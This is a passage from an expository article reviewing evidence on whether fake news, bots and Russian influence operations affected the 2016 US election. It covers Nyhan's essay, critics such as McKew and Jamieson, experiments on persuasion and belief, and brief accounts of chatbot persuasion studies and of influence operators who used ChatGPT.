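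*Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2021), the published version, examines the link between bot and human activity using millions of tweets from the month before and the month after the election. The researchers flagged accounts as possible bots if, for example, they tweeted unusually often, posted repeatedly between midnight and 6 a.m. or repeated identical messages. They measured activity in ten-minute intervals. After pro-Trump bots posted, human Trump supporters tweeted more, but most of the response was over within a couple of hours. Clinton supporters reacted much less to the same bots.

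Bot activity helped predict human activity shortly afterward, even after an adjustment for the volume of election news. This timing suggests that bots may have influenced people but doesn't prove it, since both could have been reacting to something the count of news stories missed, such as a moment in a debate. The bots were also not necessarily Russian, and an enthusiastic person who tweeted all night could resemble a bot.

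The link to votes is weaker still. Trump won more votes in states where a larger share of election tweets favored him, but probably because he had more supporters there, so the tweets themselves may not have produced any votes. In the 2021 version of their paper, Gorodnichenko and colleagues no longer listed a contribution to Trump's vote among their main findings. They concluded that bots could increase polarization and said they could not establish causal effects from observational data.

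### Online ads and conversations with AI

Since 2018, experiments in new settings have tested Nyhan's general premise that political persuasion seldom works. The largest test of online advertising supports it. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. Almost 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users took part. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout or on how favorably people viewed the candidates. Most presidential ads had gone to the candidates' own supporters.

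AI chatbots are the main exception so far. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point preference scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points toward him. Effects were larger in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate, and generally had more influence than video ads usually have in studies.

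A person can warm slightly to a candidate and still vote for the opponent, so a shift of a few points on such a scale does not mean that a few percent of votes would change. Still, these experiments make it harder to argue that voters' minds are nearly fixed once a presidential campaign is under way.

The chatbot experiments offer much less support for the idea that fake news swung the 2016 election. Participants had agreed to a conversation and gave it several minutes of attention, and the chatbot could answer each person's objections. People only glance at a post in a feed, and it can't respond to their objections. The experimenters also tested arguments for each candidate on people who opposed that candidate, whereas the fake articles and Russian posts of 2016 mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

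## The reaction, and the kinds of influence critics said the essay missed

The first prominent objection came from Molly McKew, a writer on information warfare who specializes in US-Russian relations. In a Twitter thread on 15 February 2018, two days after the essay appeared, she argued that Nyhan was wrong to focus on whether online material changed people's choice of candidate.

### McKew, Albright and the indictment

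In the passages that Nieman Lab reprinted, McKew began with the comparison to campaign advertising. She pointed out that the videos, images and posts of 2016 had no candidate or political committee as sponsor, so people lacked the label that helps them accept or discount an ad. She also argued that winning over opponents matters less than Nyhan assumed, because for turnout "a radicalized base is more powerful than most other factors".

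Nyhan wanted to know how many people had seen a false article. McKew's most original objection was that ideas from obscure websites could reach mainstream news and influence people who had never heard of those sites, so she wanted to track which ideas had done so. In a later exchange with Nyhan, she argued that such effects weren't speculative, because researchers could document a narrative's path from one account to the next. Since social media companies wouldn't release the data needed to measure effects on individuals, she said, it made more sense to start with narratives that had spread and estimate how far they had gone.

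McKew was right that Nyhan's figures on website visits wouldn't count people who heard a falsehood on television. But tracing a story's path can't show that it changed anyone's vote, or that it would have failed to spread without the fake accounts. Starting with the narratives that caught on also leaves out those that didn't, which makes an operation look more effective than it was.

The 16 February indictment of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) alleged a conspiracy to obstruct the agencies that enforce disclosure rules on foreign political activity. According to the Department of Justice, the operation's stated goal was to spread "distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general". Prosecutors alleged that after the election the defendants organized one rally for Trump and another against him in New York on the same day.

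That week The Washington Post also reported on research by Jonathan Albright of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Albright had analyzed more than 36,000 tweets from Russian accounts and found they mostly linked to widely read American news sources. They linked most often to Breitbart, but also to many established national and local outlets. The stories were generally accurate, and the accounts chose ones that helped Trump or hurt Clinton. Clinton Watts, a former FBI agent who studies disinformation, said links to popular sources made the accounts more credible, according to the Benton Institute's *Russia used mainstream media to manipulate American voters*.

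Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics found a similar pattern. In *What's the strategy of Russia's internet trolls?*, they reported that 30% of the IRA's links led to local or regional news sites, compared with 1.9% of links from politically interested users. The IRA shared five times as much local news as junk news. In a longer report, *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll*, they attributed most of the local links to 27 highly automated accounts posing as local outlets.

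These findings show a gap in Nyhan's evidence, because counts of visits to fake news sites can't measure an operation that mostly shared real articles. They also make a large effect on votes harder to believe, since someone who followed a link to an accurate local story read what the outlet's own audience was already reading. Most of the local stories also came from California, Kansas and Missouri, as the NYU researchers noted in the Good Authority version of their article, and none of those was a swing state in 2016.

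Albright thought Twitter exerted its influence through a small elite. He called it the place to mislead "the 1-2% of susceptible journalists, policymakers, techies, and opinion leaders", and told Nieman Lab that it had little effect on ordinary citizens beyond helping to set the daily news agenda. He expected Facebook, Instagram and YouTube to have affected the public more. He said he had most of the data to prove the point about the news agenda but had not yet written it up, so it was still a hypothesis.

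### Turnout

McKew offered no measurements for her claim about a radicalized base. By 2020, Nyhan, Guess and several colleagues had some. For *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*, they ran experiments within two YouGov surveys, one in summer 2018 and one just before that year's midterm elections. They randomly assigned people to read a false article favoring the Democrats, a false article favoring the Republicans, or a neutral story.

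People who read either false article said they were more likely to vote, and whether the article favored their own party made no significant difference. In 2016, Trump supporters read far more such articles, so even an equal effect on every reader would have helped him.

This is the best experimental support for McKew's argument, but it is modest. The researchers recorded what people said they would do, not whether they voted, and thought the effect was probably short-lived. Among people who had not read a false article in the experiment, those whose browsing records showed visits to untrustworthy websites were no more likely than the others to plan to vote.

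False or hostile content could also keep people from voting. One of the IRA's best-known creations was Blacktivist, a Facebook page that posed as a Black activist group and appeared to be more popular than the Black Lives Matter page. According to the Social Science Research Council's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths*, automated accounts and IRA employees inflated the page's likes, shares and comments by an unknown amount. Eady and colleagues included Clinton supporters who didn't vote in one of their measures and found no gain for Trump, but they studied only Twitter.

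### The stolen emails and the press

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a veteran researcher on political communication, argued in *Cyberwar: How Russian Hackers and Trolls Helped Elect a President* (2018) that Russia had probably affected the result. The book covered both the trolls and the stolen Democratic emails. According to Columbia Journalism Review's February 2019 summary of her case, many voters were undecided and susceptible, and the press had spread the propaganda by writing constantly about Clinton's emails. Trump's margins were so narrow that a small effect would have been enough to change the result.

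Most of Nyhan's objections don't apply to the leaked emails. News organizations reported on them to a mass audience, including undecided voters, who could learn about them without visiting a fake news site or encountering a troll. On 9 October 2016, two days after WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, a debate moderator asked Clinton about a leaked excerpt from one of her paid speeches.

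That coverage reached almost everyone, so researchers have no obvious comparison group and its effect is very hard to measure. The phrase "Clinton's emails" also referred to the FBI's investigation of the private server she had used as secretary of state, a story that did not depend on Russian hacking. Only coverage of the stolen emails supports Jamieson's case, and voters may not have distinguished between the two stories.

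Other writers blamed the press without giving Russia a central role. Duncan Watts and David Rothschild, then both at Microsoft Research, argued in late 2017 that misinformation probably had no noticeable effect on the election and that people should blame the mainstream media. A writer at the political newsletter Slow Boring later argued that mainstream coverage had damaged Clinton and reached more people than any information operation.

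Guess told Columbia Journalism Review that fake news mostly reached people who were already inclined to believe it, so its effect was "more or less just confirmation bias". That is a fair answer about fake articles, but it doesn't address the stolen emails. Nyhan (2019) nevertheless called Russian hacking and information operations together "relatively inconsequential" to the outcome. He had evidence that fake news sites and Russian posts made up little of what people saw, but no comparable evidence about the hacking, because his browsing study did not measure coverage of the emails. Jamieson's argument from narrow margins shows how small an effect could have decided the election, but it doesn't show that the hacking or information operations had such an effect.

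Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 show how McKew's measure and Nyhan's can diverge. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, then tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), said the work seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published it. Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials issued denials, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

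Both campaigns had some success by McKew's standard, since their material reached real newsrooms or forced a government response. Nyhan's standard requires knowing how many people read the articles, because the number published reveals little on its own. The Record reported that the Iranian operators' social media comments appeared to draw little attention. The official denials may have introduced the Russian claims to new readers, but those readers also learned that officials disputed them.

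### False beliefs

People can believe a false story without changing their vote, and there is firmer evidence that fake news affects beliefs. In the fall 2018 experiment by Guess, Nyhan and their colleagues, one false article claimed that the financier George Soros was sponsoring a caravan of migrants from Central America. The other suggested that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, played a part in the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Each article made readers more likely to believe its central claim. The Kushner story had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, while the Soros story affected both parties about equally, perhaps because the rumor was already widespread.

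The articles had no measurable effect on feelings about the media or the two parties. The researchers may have underestimated the effects, because a programming error had given every participant a media literacy lesson beforehand and a single article is little exposure. They concluded that the most worrying thing about untrustworthy websites was how often those sites misled people.

For *Social media’s contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (2019), R. Kelly Garrett of Ohio State University studied how beliefs changed over whole campaigns. He surveyed panels of Americans three times during each of the 2012 and 2016 elections and, like Eady and colleagues, compared each person's answers with their earlier ones. In 2012, people who used social media more for politics became slightly less accurate about Barack Obama. At the extreme, daily users who got political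 information in several ways could score almost half a point lower on a five-point scale than people who didn't use social media. Garrett found no such effect on beliefs about Obama's opponent, Mitt Romney.

In 2016 Garrett asked about campaign issues and found that social media use had no overall effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs. He did not repeat his questions about candidates, the only kind of falsehood for which he had found an effect in 2012. He also did not measure exposure to particular false stories. His results are compatible with the experiment if false articles mislead their readers but make up little of what most people see.

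### Distrust and the alarm about fake news

The IRA's stated goal was to spread distrust, which Nyhan's essay had listed among the possible harms. People who visited untrustworthy websites in 2018 trusted the media less than others. But reading a false article in the experiment did not lower trust in the media, so the researchers suggested that distrust may lead people to such sites.

Warnings about fake news might also do damage. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) suggested that even a small amount of misinformation could reduce public trust, "especially when the scale of the problem is exaggerated". They cited a finding that Americans believe 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Using surveys in Britain and the United States, Altay and Acerbi (2023) traced fear of misinformation to people's low opinion of others'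 judgment in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*.

Reason's *Russian Propaganda Has Succeeded in Persuading Credulous Americans* was a more polemical version of this argument, presenting the alarm itself as the propaganda's success. Its main example was a widely cited list of supposed Russian bots on Twitter. Yoel Roth, who led Twitter's trust and safety work, complained in a 2018 internal email that the list included legitimate right-leaning accounts. Such mistakes can give people good reason to distrust later warnings.

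There is still little evidence that alarm reduces trust. Surveys show that people are worried and overestimate the problem, but not that warnings made them more cynical. To show that, researchers would have to answer the questions Nyhan asked about fake news, including how many people saw the warnings and whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

Concern about AI has renewed the argument. Experts quoted by Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* feared that AI-made campaign ads would lead voters to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. The technologist Aviv Ovadya had described a similar danger the week Nyhan's essay appeared, which he called "reality apathy": people face so much misinformation that they stop following the news.

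### Later uses of the essay and Nyhan's own revisions

Journalists drew firmer conclusions from Nyhan's work than he had in 2018. In 2019, Columbia Journalism Review called it a "myth" that fake news had swung the election, although a lack of evidence for an effect does not prove there was none. Nyhan had encouraged the word "myth" by likening the belief to the legend that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *War of the Worlds* caused mass panic, a story newspapers had promoted to discredit radio.

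When The New Republic cited the essay later that year, it repeated Nyhan's caution about huge effects but used the essay to support a different argument, that the real problem was right-wing outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Nyhan's evidence doesn't easily support that argument, because if minds are hard to change, they should be hard for partisan television to change too. In a 2023 interview with Ethan Zuckerman for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Nyhan described an experiment in which Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to stop watching for a month. He said the viewers reconsidered how far they could trust Fox but did not reevaluate their politics.

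According to the University of Michigan, Nyhan wrote in his 2019 article that the most worrying misinformation in American politics came from elected officials who dominate news coverage. The First Amendment Coalition, summarizing the same article, noted that Trump had made more than 8,000 false claims in his first two years in office. Nyhan also wrote that media coverage of political deepfakes far exceeded the evidence of a crisis.

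By the time of the Zuckerman interview, Nyhan wanted researchers to spend less time on mass persuasion and more on specific harms, such as threats to democracy, resistance to vaccines and targeted violence. He said misinformation had helped make possible the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. He had also become more worried that the small groups who consume the most extreme material might act on it or influence politicians who would. In 2018 he had found their prominence in the audience reassuring because they weren't swing voters.

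The 2024 article with Budak, which appeared in *Nature*, combined these arguments. It also estimated that the IRA's posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in Facebook's news feed. On the role of the press, Nyhan and his co-authors, who included Watts and Rothschild, took a view close to McKew's. They wrote that when politicians and journalists repeat a viral falsehood, it often reaches many more people than it did online. But while McKew had described stories rising from fringe accounts into the mainstream, Budak and colleagues thought the false claims in mainstream coverage often began with politicians. If they are right, removing trolls will do little to stop the most widely heard falsehoods.

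Critics of the *Nature* article focused on its definitions. In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) argued that it counted only false claims from unreliable "click bait" sources, and that the effects would look much larger if researchers included hyperpartisan content from mainstream outlets. Their description is too narrow, since the article also drew on studies of extremist YouTube channels and vaccine-skeptical content. Their broader point is sound, as illustrated by the jump from 27% to 44% in Nyhan's own estimate of the 2016 audience. The psychologist Sander van der Linden likewise argued on Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that misleading information should count along with fabrication.

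Van der Linden then joined Ecker, Tay and colleagues in a longer reply, *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025). They argued that misinformation is common enough to matter under any reasonably inclusive definition, and that it affects important behavior as well as beliefs. Altay and Mercier answered in *Misinformation is a symptom* (2026) that false claims shape the form mistaken beliefs take but don't necessarily cause the behavior that goes with them. In their view, someone who already distrusts doctors may believe a false claim about vaccines and refuse the vaccine, but would have refused it anyway.

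CREST's *Psychological interventions to combat misinformation* makes the obvious counterargument that something with deeper causes can still have effects of its own. Its examples include vaccine hesitancy and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which are close to the harms Nyhan had named in 2023. The two sides therefore disagree less about those cases than the titles of their work suggest, and neither case is evidence that fake news changed votes in 2016.
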